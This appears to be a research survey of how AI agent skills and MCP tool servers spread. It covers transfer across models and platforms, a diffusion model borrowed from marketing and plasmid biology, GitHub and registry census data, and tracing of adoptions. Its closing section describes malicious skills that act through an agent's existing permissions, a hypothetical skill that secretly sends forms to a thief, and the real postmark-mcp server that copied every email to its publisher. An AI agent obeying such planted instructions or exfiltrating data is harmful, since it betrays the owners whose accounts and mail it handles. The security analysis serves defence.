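A skill produces worse results when it is moved to a weaker model. *SkillAdam* (2026) took skills optimised with GPT-5.5 and gave them unchanged to GPT-5.4-mini, which reached 81.3% of the larger model's performance on average. Part of the shortfall must come from the smaller model itself. Developing a skill with several models may make it more portable. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skills based on the work of several models led to 73.1% accuracy, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills based on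 a single model's work.

In the same paper, a PDF skill refined for one professional role improved results in that role by 6.2 or 11.7 points but lowered them in the other role by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Changing the work did more harm here than changing the model did in most of these experiments. The colleague with the PDF forms could see a similar drop if the skill was refined for a different kind of work.

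Most of these papers introduce a method for producing skills, and successful transfer counts in the method's favour, so the results probably lean optimistic. They also seem to conflict with SkillsBench, where self-written skills did harm. Testing probably explains the difference. The agents in SkillsBench wrote their skills before attempting the task, whereas the system in *SkillGen* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) writes a skill from records of successful and failed attempts, tries it out and revises it.

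### Skills written for another agent program

A skill can also depend on the program around the model. Seddik traced copies between repositories and reports that a third of the copies between agents' skill folders now cross platforms, for example from Claude Code's folder to Codex's. People often copy these skills without changing them. Skills in other agents' folders frequently name tools that only Claude Code provides, and Seddik checked 56 of these cases by hand and found that all were genuine.

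Seddik compared the files without running them, so this doesn't prove that the copies fail. If a skill mentions Claude Code's tool for searching files, another agent may simply use its own. More is lost if the skill relies on something the new program lacks, such as a way to hand part of the work to a second agent. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* reports twelve transfers between Claude Code and Codex, and all twelve did better than using no skill, by a little over three points on average. So a skill can still help in a different program, though this may not hold for skills that name a missing tool.

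Recipients can edit a skill to suit their agent. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined what people changed in their own GitHub copies of six popular skill collections. The researchers found 1,126 sets of changes and sorted them into 46 types, using a language model for most of the sorting and checking a sample of its labels.

- In 18.2% of cases people edited the header, and most of these edits changed the description, which determines when an agent loads the skill.
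- They added steps to the procedure in 17.8%, rules for choosing between options in 15.1%, and strict requirements or prohibitions in 14.6%.
- They adapted the skill to a different agent program or tool in 11.5%, and translated it into another human language in equally many.

Changes to SKILL.md appeared in 79.8% of cases and changes to scripts in 23.3%. One collection supplied over 60% of the cases, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

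Wu and colleagues find it paradoxical that people publish skills for reuse and recipients then put effort into rewriting them. The recipients in the study did this, but they were a minority. The researchers started with 67,264 copies of the six collections and excluded about 90% because nobody had worked on them after the first few minutes. Gao and colleagues, whose figure Seddik cites, found that developers never modified 53% of the skills they reused from registries. Some of those skills presumably worked as they were, and others may never have run.

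### Installed, loaded and useful

An installed skill is useful only if the agent loads it and then does better than it would have done without it.

Agents leave many installed skills unopened. Even when Li, Tagkopoulos and Tagkopoulos supplied the right skills, GPT-5-mini used them in only 69.2% of tasks. Li, Liu and colleagues found that failing to open a skill was usually not the main problem in their tests, but they gave their agents only a few relevant skills. An owner's library might also hold dozens of irrelevant ones. Dong and colleagues plan to measure the effect of this difference by comparing agents given no skill, a hand-picked skill or a whole installed library. Their list of 11 models includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but they have not published results.

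To measure usefulness, Ma and colleagues run the same tasks with and without the skill and calculate

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{n_{01} - n_{10}}{m}$$

where $n_{01}$ is the number of tasks that the agent fails without the skill and passes with it, $n_{10}$ is the number that it passes without the skill and fails with it, and $m$ is the number of tasks. A skill that repairs 10 tasks out of 100 and breaks 4 has a net effect of 6 points. Its owner might still reject it if the four broken tasks were payroll.

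An agent can load a skill, follow it and perform no better, as GPT-5-mini did on Terminal-Bench. Install counts and Seddik's count of adoptions therefore give at most an upper limit on how far useful capabilities have spread. But a harmful skill can do damage whether or not it helps with the task.

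## How fast a skill could spread through a population of agents

An agent can get a skill from a registry, from another agent that has it, or from its own parent agent, and it loses the skill when somebody deletes it. How common the skill becomes depends on the balance between these processes, which one short equation can describe. The examples below use illustrative rates rather than measurements of real agents, so the results show how the processes interact and are not forecasts.

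### An equation for gains and losses

Let $p$ be the share of agents that carry the skill. Its rate of change is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = (a + \beta p)(1 - p) + s\,p(1 - p) - \delta p$$

| Symbol | Process | Example with the expense skill |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Uptake from a registry | An owner finds the skill in a marketplace and installs it |
| $\beta$ | Uptake from other carriers | An owner copies it from a colleague's workspace or a public repository |
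| $s$ | Growth advantage of carriers | Owners clone agents that can do expense reports more often than agents that can't |
| $\delta$ | Loss or removal | An owner deletes the skill, or moves an agent and leaves it behind |

All four are weekly rates unless the text gives another unit. The factor $(1 - p)$ appears in the first term because only agents without the skill can acquire it. Registry uptake doesn't depend on how many agents already have the skill, but uptake from carriers does, because an owner is more likely to come across a common skill than a rare one.

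The term with $s$ covers vertical inheritance. Suppose that owners clone carriers at a rate of $g + s$ and all other agents at a rate of $g$. Cloning then raises the carriers' share at a rate of $s\,p(1-p)$. If $s$ is zero, cloning doesn't change the share, however fast it happens. For example, if every lineage doubles each week, a skill can reach thousands of new agents without becoming any more common.

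The equation counts adoptions, so it doesn't cover changes an owner later makes to a remote tool server. Those changes reach all connected agents without spreading from one agent to another.

Marketing researchers have used the first term for decades. Frank Bass introduced it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on sales of eleven kinds of household goods. He assumed that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many people have already bought the product. *The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, splits the chance of a purchase into a constant part, which corresponds to $a$, and a part that grows with the number of previous buyers, which corresponds to $\beta$. With $s = \delta = 0$, the equation for skills is the Bass model.

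For a room thermostat, Lilien and colleagues use 0.1 for the constant part and 0.41 for imitation. If those are yearly rates, sales peak after just under three years, and 99% of the eventual buyers own one after about twelve. Sales climb to a peak and then fall if imitation is stronger than the constant part; otherwise they are highest at launch. In principle, the same pattern in a skill's weekly installations could show whether a registry or other carriers drive its spread, although one recommendation from a popular account could also produce a peak.

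### When a rare skill can spread

Without a registry, $a = 0$ and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,[(\beta + s)(1 - p) - \delta]$$

While the skill is rare, $1 - p$ is close to 1, and the bracket is close to $\beta + s - \delta$. A rare skill therefore spreads only if $\beta + s$ exceeds $\delta$. If it does, the share grows until the bracket reaches zero, at

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{\delta}{\beta + s}$$

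Biologists have a similar condition for plasmids. *The Population Biology of Bacterial Plasmids* (Stewart and Levin, 1977) models a population in which some bacteria carry a plasmid and can pass it to the others. It considers bacteria in a chemostat, a vessel where nutrients flow in and liquid and cells flow out at a steady rate, and bacteria that are repeatedly moved to fresh medium. In the model, the plasmid could establish itself under a broad range of conditions, even when its carriers grew much more slowly than other cells.

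*Nasty Viruses, Costly Plasmids, Population Dynamics* gives a chemostat example of this condition. The outflow removes cells at a rate of 0.2, and plasmid-free cells grow just fast enough to replace themselves. Carriers grow 5% more slowly, so they fall behind at a rate of 0.01. They also lose the plasmid at a rate of 0.001, because division sometimes leaves one daughter cell without a copy. To offset both losses, each carrier must produce new carriers by transfer at a rate above 0.011. In the notation for skills, $s = -0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$, so $\beta$ must exceed 0.011.

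A plasmid's transfer rate depends on how crowded the cells are. At half the example's density of 100 million cells, carriers would meet half as many recipients. Skills probably don't behave this way. An agent's owner doesn't look through twice as many repositories just because twice as many exist, so the equation for skills uses the share of carriers rather than their number.

A registry removes the threshold. At $p = 0$ the equation gives $dp/dt = a$, so the share rises from zero whatever the other rates are, and some agents will have the skill for as long as it stays listed. Suppose $a = 0.01$, $\beta + s = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$. Owners delete this skill twice as fast as it could spread by itself, so it would die out without a registry, but with one it settles at about 15% of agents.

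If the registry then removes the listing, the skill starts to disappear, but at these rates its prevalence takes about a year to fall below 1%. If $\beta + s$ were greater than $\delta$, the remaining carriers could sustain the skill without the registry.

### Spread times

When $a$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the odds $p/(1-p)$ grow exponentially at the rate $\beta + s$. To go from 1% to 99%, the odds have to rise from 1 to 99 to 99 to 1, a factor of 9,801. The time this takes is

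$$t = \frac{\ln 9801}{\beta + s} \approx \frac{9.19}{\beta + s}$$

With registry uptake alone, the share is $p = 1 - e^{-at}$ and reaches 99% after $\ln(100)/a$, or about $4.61/a$.

| Case | Rates | Start | Time to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance alone | $s = 0.1$ a week | 1% | About 92 weeks |
| Inheritance and uptake from carriers | $s = 0.1$, $\beta = 1$ a week | 1% | About 8 weeks |
| Fast registry alone | $a = 0.5$ a day | None | About 9 days |
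| Slow registry alone | $a = 0.001$ a week | None | About 88 years |
| Slow registry and uptake from carriers | $a = 0.001$, $\beta = 1$ a week | None | About 11 weeks |

Adding horizontal transfer to inheritance cuts the time from 92 weeks to 8, partly because $\beta$ is ten times as large as $s$ in the example. Equal rates would only have halved the time. $\beta$ may also be larger than $s$ in practice, because a new clone needs an owner with work for it and the money to run it, whereas copying a folder to an existing agent costs almost nothing.

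The nine-day case also depends on an extreme rate. At 0.5 a day, 39% of the agents that still lack the skill install it within a day. That is closer to an automatic update than to people browsing a catalogue, and Seddik found that new skills on GitHub reached few of their eventual adopters in the first week. A registry's advantage over inheritance doesn't depend on the rate. If carriers increased through inheritance at the same 0.5 a day, the skill would take about 18 days to go from 1% to 99%, twice as long as with the registry, because inheritance relies on existing carriers, which are scarce at the beginning.

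A registry that few people use can make a large difference if carriers also pass the skill on. The slow registry in the table reaches only one agent in a thousand each week, so it would take most of a century to bring a skill to 99% of agents by itself. Copying from carriers can't start until at least one agent has the skill. When both operate, a new skill goes from no agents to 99% of them in less than three months, because the registry supplies the first carriers and most of the remaining agents copy the skill from carriers.

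The early part of a spread is easy to overlook. If a skill starts with one carrier among a million agents and spreads only through carriers, it takes about as long to reach 1% of agents as it does to go from 1% to 99%. At $\beta + s = 1.1$, each stage takes a little over eight weeks. Somebody who first notices the skill at 1% has missed about half of the time it takes to reach nearly all agents.

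### A skill that harms its carriers

A skill can spread even if its carriers do worse than other agents, so that owners clone them less often or replace them sooner. With $s = -0.2$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and no registry, the skill spreads because $\beta + s = 0.3$ exceeds $\delta$. Its share settles at $1 - 0.1/0.3$, or two thirds of all agents. Starting from 1%, it reaches 60% in about 32 weeks. With inheritance alone ($\beta = 0$), its share would shrink from the first day.

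*Persistence and reversal of plasmid-mediated antibiotic resistance* reports the same contrast in laboratory bacteria. A plasmid that reduced its hosts' fitness and couldn't move between cells was gone from the population after two weeks without antibiotics. When the plasmid could transfer, its carriers soon dominated the population despite their reduced fitness.

For skills, $s$ includes only harm that changes how often people clone or scrap an agent. A skill that fills in forms badly will lower $s$ because owners notice, but one that fills them in well and secretly sends them to a thief may leave $s$ at zero or even raise it, since its carriers look like good agents to clone. With $s = 0$ and the other rates unchanged, the thief's skill would settle at 80%.

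In nature, however, plasmids that burden their hosts don't usually take over. Hernández-Beltrán, San Millán and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematical Models of Plasmid Population Dynamics*, discuss a model in which such a plasmid can survive purely as a parasite when it transfers often and selection is weak. In theory it could spread to every cell, but the burdened population would then be more likely to lose out to populations with fewer plasmids. Similarly, a company whose agents all share a harmful skill could lose work to a competitor. The equation leaves out this kind of competition because it treats all agents as one population.

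### Why most introductions could fail

So far $p$ has changed smoothly, which is reasonable when thousands of agents carry the skill but not when only one does. A single carrier might pass the skill to several agents, or its owner might delete the skill before another agent copies it. The reproduction number $R$ is the average number of agents that acquire the skill from one carrier. When $s = 0$ and the skill is rare, a carrier keeps it for an average of $1/\delta$ weeks and passes it on at rate $\beta$, so $R = \beta/\delta$. The threshold for spread is then $R = 1$.

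Two skills with the same $R$ can have very different chances of getting started. If all carriers are equally likely to pass the skill on, the number of recipients per carrier follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent random events. In human disease, some people infect far more others than average. *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues, 2005) examined data on outbreaks and found that these differences strongly affect them.

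A negative binomial distribution can describe such uneven spread. It has a mean $R$ and a dispersion parameter $k$, and a smaller $k$ means that fewer carriers do most of the passing on. The probability that a carrier passes the skill to nobody is

$$P_0 = \left(1 + \frac{R}{k}\right)^{-k}$$

A chain that starts with one carrier dies out only if the chain from each of its recipients dies out too. The probability of extinction, $q$, is therefore the smallest solution of

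$$q = \left(1 + \frac{R(1-q)}{k}\right)^{-k}$$

Seddik measured $k = 0.086$ for skills on GitHub. The table combines this value with an assumed $R$ of 2, which nobody has measured.

| With $R = 2$ | Poisson | Negative binomial, $k = 0.086$ |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers that pass the skill to nobody | 14% | 76% |
| Carriers that pass it to ten or more | Under 0.01% | 6% |
| Single introductions that die out | 20% | 90% |

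In the uneven case, the 6% of carriers with ten or more recipients account for about 72% of all transfers. Most skills disappear without reaching one of these carriers, even though the average carrier passes its skill to two others. But a skill that reaches one can gain many carriers at once, and its early growth will look much faster than on the smooth curve.

A skill is much more likely to spread if it is introduced repeatedly. If each introduction has a 90% chance of dying out and the introductions are independent, the chance that at least one leads to a lasting spread is about 65% with ten introductions and 88% with twenty. The introductions wouldn't be independent if all the copies went to owners who ignore the same kinds of skill.

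The value of $k$ describes repositories, not agents. Some repositories acquired their skills near the end of the study and had little time to pass them on, which probably makes the spread look more uneven than it is. Averaging Seddik's data over all adoptions can't give a realistic $R$ either. Each recorded adoption has at most one source, so the average number passed on per adoption can't exceed 1, even for a skill that spread quickly at first.

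Forecasts based on famous skills have a similar problem. Lilien and colleagues warn that analysts mostly fit the Bass model to successful products and know little about the sales of failed ones, which makes forecasts for new products too favourable. If 90% of introductions die out, rates estimated from the survivors would be a poor guide to how the next skill will spread.

### Where the assumptions fail

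**Even mixing.** The equation treats every agent as equally likely to meet any carrier, as the Bass model does with buyers and plasmid models commonly do with cells. *Ecological theory sheds light on plasmid diversity and dynamics*, for example, builds on Stewart and Levin's work and sets the transfer rate proportional to the density of carriers times the density of plasmid-free cells. This assumption suits a well-stirred flask better than a surface, where a cell can reach only its neighbours.

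GitHub looks more like the surface, since 64.2% of repositories in Seddik's network share no skill with any other, and the larger groups among the rest each centre on one topic. An accounting skill may circulate among finance projects for a long time without reaching a game developer. But weak links can be enough to carry a skill between groups. Suppose two equal groups have $\beta = 1$ within each group and $\beta = 0.01$ between them. If the skill starts at 1% in one group and is absent from the other, the second group reaches 1% about three and a half weeks later. A group with no links to the others can get the skill only through a separate introduction or a registry.

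**Constant rates.** If every carrier contributed equally to a skill's spread, doubling the number of carriers would double the uptake from them. Seddik found that uptake of single skills grew less than proportionally with the number of repositories that had them. If uptake from carriers grew with the square root of $p$, for example, each carrier would bring in more new carriers when the skill was rare than when it was common. A skill with even a few carriers would then spread at first whatever the value of $\delta$, so the threshold would no longer apply, and later growth would be slower than exponential.

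Seddik reports that people mostly copy skills in large sets, and that the odds of choosing a repository as the source rise with its number of past copies to the power of 1.64. If two sources are otherwise alike and one has twice as many past copies, its odds are about three times as high. How a single skill spreads may therefore depend on whether a popular collection includes it. In the equation, inclusion would be a sudden jump in the rate of uptake that has little to do with the skill itself.

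Rates can also change because the carriers change. Hernández-Beltrán and colleagues describe an experiment in which a plasmid that burdened its hosts and could not transfer itself declined exponentially at first, but then persisted at a low frequency, although a simple model predicted extinction. Some of the bacteria had evolved so that the plasmid burdened them much less. An owner who edits a borrowed skill to suit a particular agent may have a similar effect, since the edited version is less trouble to keep.

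It is also not always clear what should count as a loss. If an owner pastes the six steps of the expense skill into the agent's AGENTS.md file and deletes the folder, $p$ falls although the agent can still write the report. Similarly, a cell can move a useful gene from a plasmid to its chromosome, which makes the plasmid a redundant burden. Bergstrom, Lipsitch and Levin wrote in *Natural selection, infectious transfer, and the existence conditions for bacterial plasmids* that although plasmids are common, biologists poorly understood what maintains them. Usefulness alone may not keep a skill's file in circulation either, because owners can copy the procedure elsewhere and delete the file. A falling install count could therefore mean that owners have absorbed the procedure or that they have given it up.

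**Equal compatibility.** Some agents lack the tools, permissions or model that a skill needs. If only a share $c$ of agents can take it up, carriers waste some of their contacts on the others. With $a = s = 0$, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \beta p(c - p) - \delta p$$

and the skill settles at $c - \delta/\beta$, or dies out if that is negative. Take $\beta = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$. When every agent is compatible, the skill settles at two thirds of them. When half are, it settles at only 17% of all agents, and when 30% are, it disappears. A modest fall in compatibility can therefore push a skill below the threshold.

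This holds only if owners of incompatible agents don't keep the skill. On GitHub they often seem to keep it, since Seddik found unadapted copies in other agents' folders. Someone can copy the skill from such a folder to an agent that has the tools it names. The file can then spread as if $c$ were close to 1, while the share of agents that can use it stays much lower.

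## How far and how fast skills and tool servers have spread so far

Nobody has counted the agents that carry a given skill, so the share $p$ in the equation is unknown for every real skill. Researchers have instead counted files, registry listings and copies between repositories. These counts show that the supply of skills and tool servers has grown very quickly, but they are weaker evidence of how often a skill moves from one owner to another.

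### Skills on GitHub and in marketplaces

Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026), in *GitSkills*, found 3,797,117 SKILL.md files on GitHub in July 2026, nine months after Anthropic introduced the format. The files were in 282,200 public repositories belonging to 195,841 accounts. GitHub's search reported a total of only about 349,000 and returns at most 1,000 results per query, so the researchers divided the search by file size until they could retrieve every result in each range. Their count is still a minimum, because the search leaves out private repositories, inactive ones and most forks (copies of a repository under another account). Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, report that GitHub has over 300 million repositories, so fewer than one in a thousand is known to hold a skill.

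The files contain only 1,877,981 distinct texts, and 50.5% of the files are byte-for-byte copies of another file. Some copies may be in the same repository as the original, for instance if a project keeps separate skills folders for Claude Code and Codex, so this percentage doesn't measure how many skills have spread from one project to another.

Seddik used a stricter selection from the same collection. It excludes forks, files with an invalid header and files from before October 2025, leaving 1,612,846 distinct skills in 259,596 repositories.

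Growth over time is harder to measure. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that SkillsMP, a marketplace that collects skills from public repositories, had over 2 million listings and had quadrupled in six months. Cao and colleagues found that updates to software-engineering skills rose sharply after December 2025 and mostly kept rising until May. However, they counted only the latest update to each skill, so recent months would show more updates even if activity had been constant.

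Other marketplaces are much smaller. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) uses a copy of the Skills.sh catalogue with 133,149 skills from 8,808 publishers. Of these, 58,311 had at least ten downloads a week. Only 6.3% of the skills in Cao and colleagues' study appeared in more than one marketplace, but the researchers matched skills by repository address and would have missed any republished at another address.

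A few large collections account for many of the skills. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) covers 138,133 distinct skills. One repository contributed 17,284 of them, while 47.0% of repositories contributed only one skill each.

### Tool servers in the official registry

Three papers give dated counts for the official MCP registry. Bharti (2026) followed it for 89 days in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*. Afsar (2026) downloaded all its listings twice for *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) gives a count from August.

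| Date in 2026 | Servers listed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 3,510 | Bharti |
| 14 July | 16,548 | Afsar |
| 28 July | 18,966 | Bharti |
| August | 21,643 | *Same Name, Different Server* |
| 22 August | 24,135 | Afsar |

The registry gained about 174 servers a day between 30 April and 14 July, and about 195 a day from then until 22 August. This growth is closer to linear than exponential, so the rate of new listings doesn't seem to have depended much on how many servers the registry already had.

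The April figure needs some caution because the registry opened in September 2025, so it would have gained only about 15 servers a day before the April count and more than ten times as many a day afterwards. Some of the later growth may also come from owners registering servers they had built earlier. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) examined 33,319 MCP-related GitHub repositories and found that their growth peaked in March 2026, before most of the registry's expansion.

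The census in *Ads for Agents* (2026) identified 155 candidate directories by November 2026, including PulseMCP with 21,587 servers and mcpservers.org with 19,479. Adding these totals would count many servers more than once.

A listed server may not work, either. In two tests, fewer than half of the sampled servers connected. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from the registry's 7,258 active servers that run locally and come as npm packages. He tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying a login. Of these, 48.8% completed the opening exchange of messages, 37.5% failed, and 13.3% needed a login. Some that failed might have worked on a second attempt. For remote servers, *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports that 76 of 179 listed addresses (42.5%) accepted a connection. The sample deliberately mixed popular and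 obscure servers, so this figure isn't an estimate for all remote servers.

Remote servers became more common in the registry between Afsar's two counts. The number available only remotely rose from 7,057 to 12,004, overtaking the number available only as local packages, which rose from 8,340 to 10,530. Afsar warns that two dates don't establish a trend. If the shift continues, more of what agents borrow will be live references, and many of these may not last long. Afsar cites an audit of 414 internet-facing servers, in which 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days.

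Developers also copy the code of tool servers. Kim and colleagues compared the code in 7,508 MCP repositories and found cloning. Afsar, who cites their study, found no near-duplicate tool descriptions on different servers, but he could compare only the 195 of 7,258 candidate servers that started. If one of those 195 had a single near-duplicate among the candidates, the chance that it was also in this group would be under 3%.

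### How Seddik dated and traced adoptions

A list of which repositories hold a skill today doesn't show which had it first. GitHub projects, however, keep a history of dated changes, called commits. Seddik used these histories to reconstruct 2,193,119 adoptions in four steps:

1. Find the first commit in which a repository has the skill. If that commit is older than the repository itself, use the repository's creation date, because forks and mirrors carry over old history.
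2. Group versions of a skill that descend from each other by editing into a skill family.
3. Look for commits that add ten or more SKILL.md files. If one earlier repository held at least half of the families in the commit that already existed, treat the commit as a copy and that repository as its source.
4. Record a transmission for each copied family that the source held first. Treat all other adoptions as individual ones without a known source.

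Suppose a team adds 40 skills in one commit, and 30 of their families already exist on GitHub. A large catalogue already held 24 of these, and an accounting project held five. The catalogue counts as the source of the 24, and the other 16 count as having no source, even if the team took five of them from the accounting project. The colleague who copied a single PDF folder would not count as a recipient, because her commit would be too small.

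The 2.2 million adoptions also include the first appearance of each skill, which is often just someone writing it. Seddik counts each distinct text as a skill, so subtracting one first appearance for each of the 1,612,846 skills leaves roughly 580,000 adoptions in which a repository acquired a text that another already had. That figure excludes borrowed skills that people edited before adding them, since an edited version counts as a new text. Still, most recorded adoptions are probably not exact copies from another repository.

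Seddik checked the method against 1,534 folders in which an installation tool had recorded when and from where it copied the skill. The reconstructed date was within seven days of the recorded one in 94.6% of cases, and the recorded source had the skill before the recipient in 99.1%. But the rule for assigning a source picked the recorded one in only 26.7% of cases. It favours the earlier repository with the largest share of the families in a commit, which is usually a catalogue.

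Seddik concludes that the network describes distribution rather than authorship. The check against installers' records of where the files actually came from suggests that many links may also show the wrong route. The order in which repositories adopted skills is much better supported than any single link between them.

### Catalogues and long chains

Seddik found that 64.2% of repositories share no skill with any other, and that the rest include 50 communities of at least 100 repositories each. Skills spread between repositories in whole catalogues or smaller bundles far more often than singly, so an agent's owner who wants one skill may receive dozens more with it.

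A small number of repositories are the source of almost all transmissions, which is reflected in the low dispersion parameter ($k = 0.086$). Part of this concentration may come from the method, because crediting the largest earlier holder tends to concentrate transmissions in large catalogues. Seddik varied the thresholds for what counts as a copy and still found that bundle copying favours sources with many past copies. But changing the thresholds doesn't remove the bias if the rule still credits the largest holder.

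The number of stars a repository has on GitHub has almost no relation to how many copies of skills it supplies. When Seddik credited repositories only for skills they had held first, just 7 of the 20 that had seemed to supply the most copies stayed in the top 20. The others had mostly acquired widely shared skills late.

The skill web-design-guidelines reached 972 adopters over 12 generations of copies, where the first generation copied from the origin, the second from the first, and so on. If the growth rate had been constant, each generation would have been about 1.6 times as large as the last, but real growth was probably much less regular. The rate for such a successful skill also can't be applied to others.

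Seddik found that new skills took weeks to reach most of the adopters they had by July 2026, when the data end. Skills published late in the study may still be gaining adopters, which would make their spread look faster than it turns out to be. The dates also aren't accurate enough to resolve anything much shorter than a week.

Seddik also flagged skills that include executable files, approve tools in advance or tell the agent to take risky actions. These appeared in 28.6% of repositories, compared with the 41.1% expected if the flags were distributed at random. Such skills might be less popular, or might mostly serve a single project.

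### Similar skills by different authors

Seddik's rule for assigning sources can't trace small-scale copying. Zhu and colleagues looked for related skills in another way, by comparing the texts. Their detector, SkillReuse, looks for clone pairs, meaning two skills so similar that one could be a copy or variant of the other. It compares the header, the prose and the code separately and calculates

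$$P = \sigma\big(\mathbf{w}^{\top}[f,\ s_y,\ s_n,\ s_c,\ s_y s_n,\ s_n s_c,\ s_y s_c,\ d] + b\big)$$

Here $s_y$, $s_n$ and $s_c$ are the similarities of the headers, the prose and the code. Their products can add to the sum when two parts match at once. $f$ is the similarity of the full texts, and $d$ compares their layout, such as length and the number of code blocks. The researchers fitted the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ to pairs with known labels, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability.

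One pair of skills shows why it helps to compare headers, prose and code separately. An author borrowed a skill that tests websites for a security flaw and moved all 26 blocks of code into other files. The two versions then had zero code similarity and only moderate prose similarity (0.60), but their headers were nearly identical (0.95) and the new version still named the original author.

The researchers tested the detector on 150 related pairs of skills and 150 unrelated ones. Half of the related pairs came from GitHub forks, and the other half were made by deliberately altering existing skills. SkillReuse found 139 of the related pairs and wrongly flagged seven unrelated ones. The 11 related pairs it missed had all been heavily rewritten.

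A clone search of 137,470 skills from SkillsMP, with a strict threshold of 0.80, found 1.06 million clone pairs involving 66.8% of the skills. In 95.3% of the pairs, the two skills had different authors. Only 14.6% of the skills were exact duplicates, so most of the similarity came from modified versions. Some accounts republish other people's skills in bulk, but this explains only part of the result, since 56.1% of the skills still had a clone when the ten largest accounts were excluded.

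The 66.8% figure is uncertain. It rises to 89.0% when the threshold is lowered from 0.80 to 0.60. The detector also scored about 5 billion pairs, nearly all of them presumably unrelated. 98% of the 1.06 million clone pairs can be genuine only if the detector wrongly flags no more than about one unrelated pair in 240,000. A test with 150 unrelated pairs is far too small to establish an error rate that low. When the researchers joined all pairs that shared a skill, one cluster contained 61,651 skills, or 45% of the total, which seem unlikely to all be versions of one skill.

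In 95.3% of pairs, the two skills have different authors, but this figure mostly describes large families. A family of 100 similar skills contains 4,950 pairs, while a family of two contains one.

Zhu and colleagues stress that similarity doesn't prove copying. Two people may write similar skills independently, perhaps because they start from the same template or ask the same model for help. Zhu and colleagues' result is compatible with Seddik's finding that most repositories share no skill, since SkillsMP lists skills rather than repositories and the detector accepts much looser matches.

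Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, estimate how many of the skills in ordinary projects are borrowed. They collected 23,199 skills from 5,876 GitHub repositories, excluding collections and any repository with more than 18 skills. They then compared the names and text of these skills with those of skills on Skills.sh that had at least 20 installations. Only 16.0% matched. That figure is probably too low, because the method misses skills that were renamed or came from elsewhere. Still, borrowing seems much less common in ordinary projects than the SkillsMP figure suggests.

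### What owners do with their copies

Gao and colleagues examined 2,462 of the borrowed skills, all related to software engineering. Developers had adopted 1,841 of them (75%) almost word for word. Among the 53% that they never modified afterwards, 40.2% lacked a later update to the original. Where both the copy and the original had changed, developers had made their own changes instead of adopting the author's revision in 62.3% of cases.

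Seddik found the same pattern in a much larger dataset. When the source of a skill changed, only 20.9% of copies picked up the change. A study Seddik cites found a higher rate for copied files of ordinary program code, which picked up security fixes in 47% to 84% of cases. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people have a stronger reason to adopt a security fix than an arbitrary edit.

Copies also rarely change together. Seddik found that when a group of repositories held identical copies of a skill, only 11.1% of changes reached every repository in the group. The odds of a change reaching them all were 3.32 times higher when they had the same owner. This suggests that updates often depend on somebody remembering where the other copies are.

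Many original skills change little. Huang and colleagues studied 84,200 skills with more than three commits each, a cutoff that already excludes the least maintained ones. Most still received limited maintenance, and frequent edits were concentrated in complex, project-specific skills, which are probably not the ones strangers find most useful to copy.

Seddik found that modified copies of skills gained the ability to run commands more often than they lost it. Owners' own edits added and removed capabilities about equally often, and the net gain came from owners replacing their copy with another version of the skill. Someone who checked the first version would therefore have to check the replacement too.

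There is no comparable evidence on tool servers. Bharti found that the records of 75.2% of servers in the official registry did not change in 89 days, but a server can change all its tools without changing its record. *Same Name, Different Server* found no tool definitions in the 72,606 version records it checked, because the registry's format has no place for them.

### Repositories are not agents

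The number of repositories with a skill could be far higher or far lower than the number of agents that use it. The repository with 17,284 skills presumably has no agent that needs them all. But if 50 developers download the same project and give its skills to their agents, the project still counts as one adopter. Skills installed only on someone's own computer or copied into private company repositories don't appear on GitHub.

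For tool servers, *MCP-Eco* (2026) comes closer to measuring actual use. Its June 2026 dataset links servers to public repositories whose configuration files name them. Such a file shows that somebody set up a connection for an agent, but not whether the agent ever called the server. Like the data on skills, the dataset leaves out private settings.

Data on losses are also poor. Seddik started from skills still on GitHub in July 2026, so skills that a repository had added and deleted before then may be missing. This makes the removal rate $\delta$ difficult to estimate, and without it we couldn't tell whether a skill's reproduction number is above 1, even with a good count of new adoptions. An estimate for agents would need records of when each agent first loaded a skill, where the skill came from and when the agent lost it.

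## How malicious skills and tool servers have reached agents

A harmful skill can spread the same way as a useful one because nobody who passes it on has to know what it does. Agents' owners and models both choose skills by what they appear to do. Popular skills then gain more users, because marketplaces rank listings by installs and people take a repository's GitHub stars as a recommendation, but neither number depends on whether the skill is safe. A listing also keeps its rank when its publisher changes the files, so an attacker can build a reputation with a harmless version and then replace it with a harmful one.

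An agent treats the instructions in a loaded skill roughly as it would a user's request, according to The Hacker News (2026). Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill therefore doesn't need a software flaw, because it can act through the accounts the agent is already logged in to. The skill gains what Unit 42 describes as complete control over the agent's identity, but only within the agent's permissions. For example, a malicious skill can't steal the owner's email if the agent can neither open it nor run programs.

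### A tool server that copied emails

In September 2025, Koi, a company that sells protection against malicious add-ons, reported what it described as the first malicious tool server in real use. The owner of Postmark, a service for sending emails, maintains an official tool server for it. A developer copied the official code and published his own version as postmark-mcp on the package registry npm. From version 1.0.16 on, it sent him a copy of every email that an agent sent through it.

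The server still did its job. Emails arrived as usual, so owners had no reason to look further.

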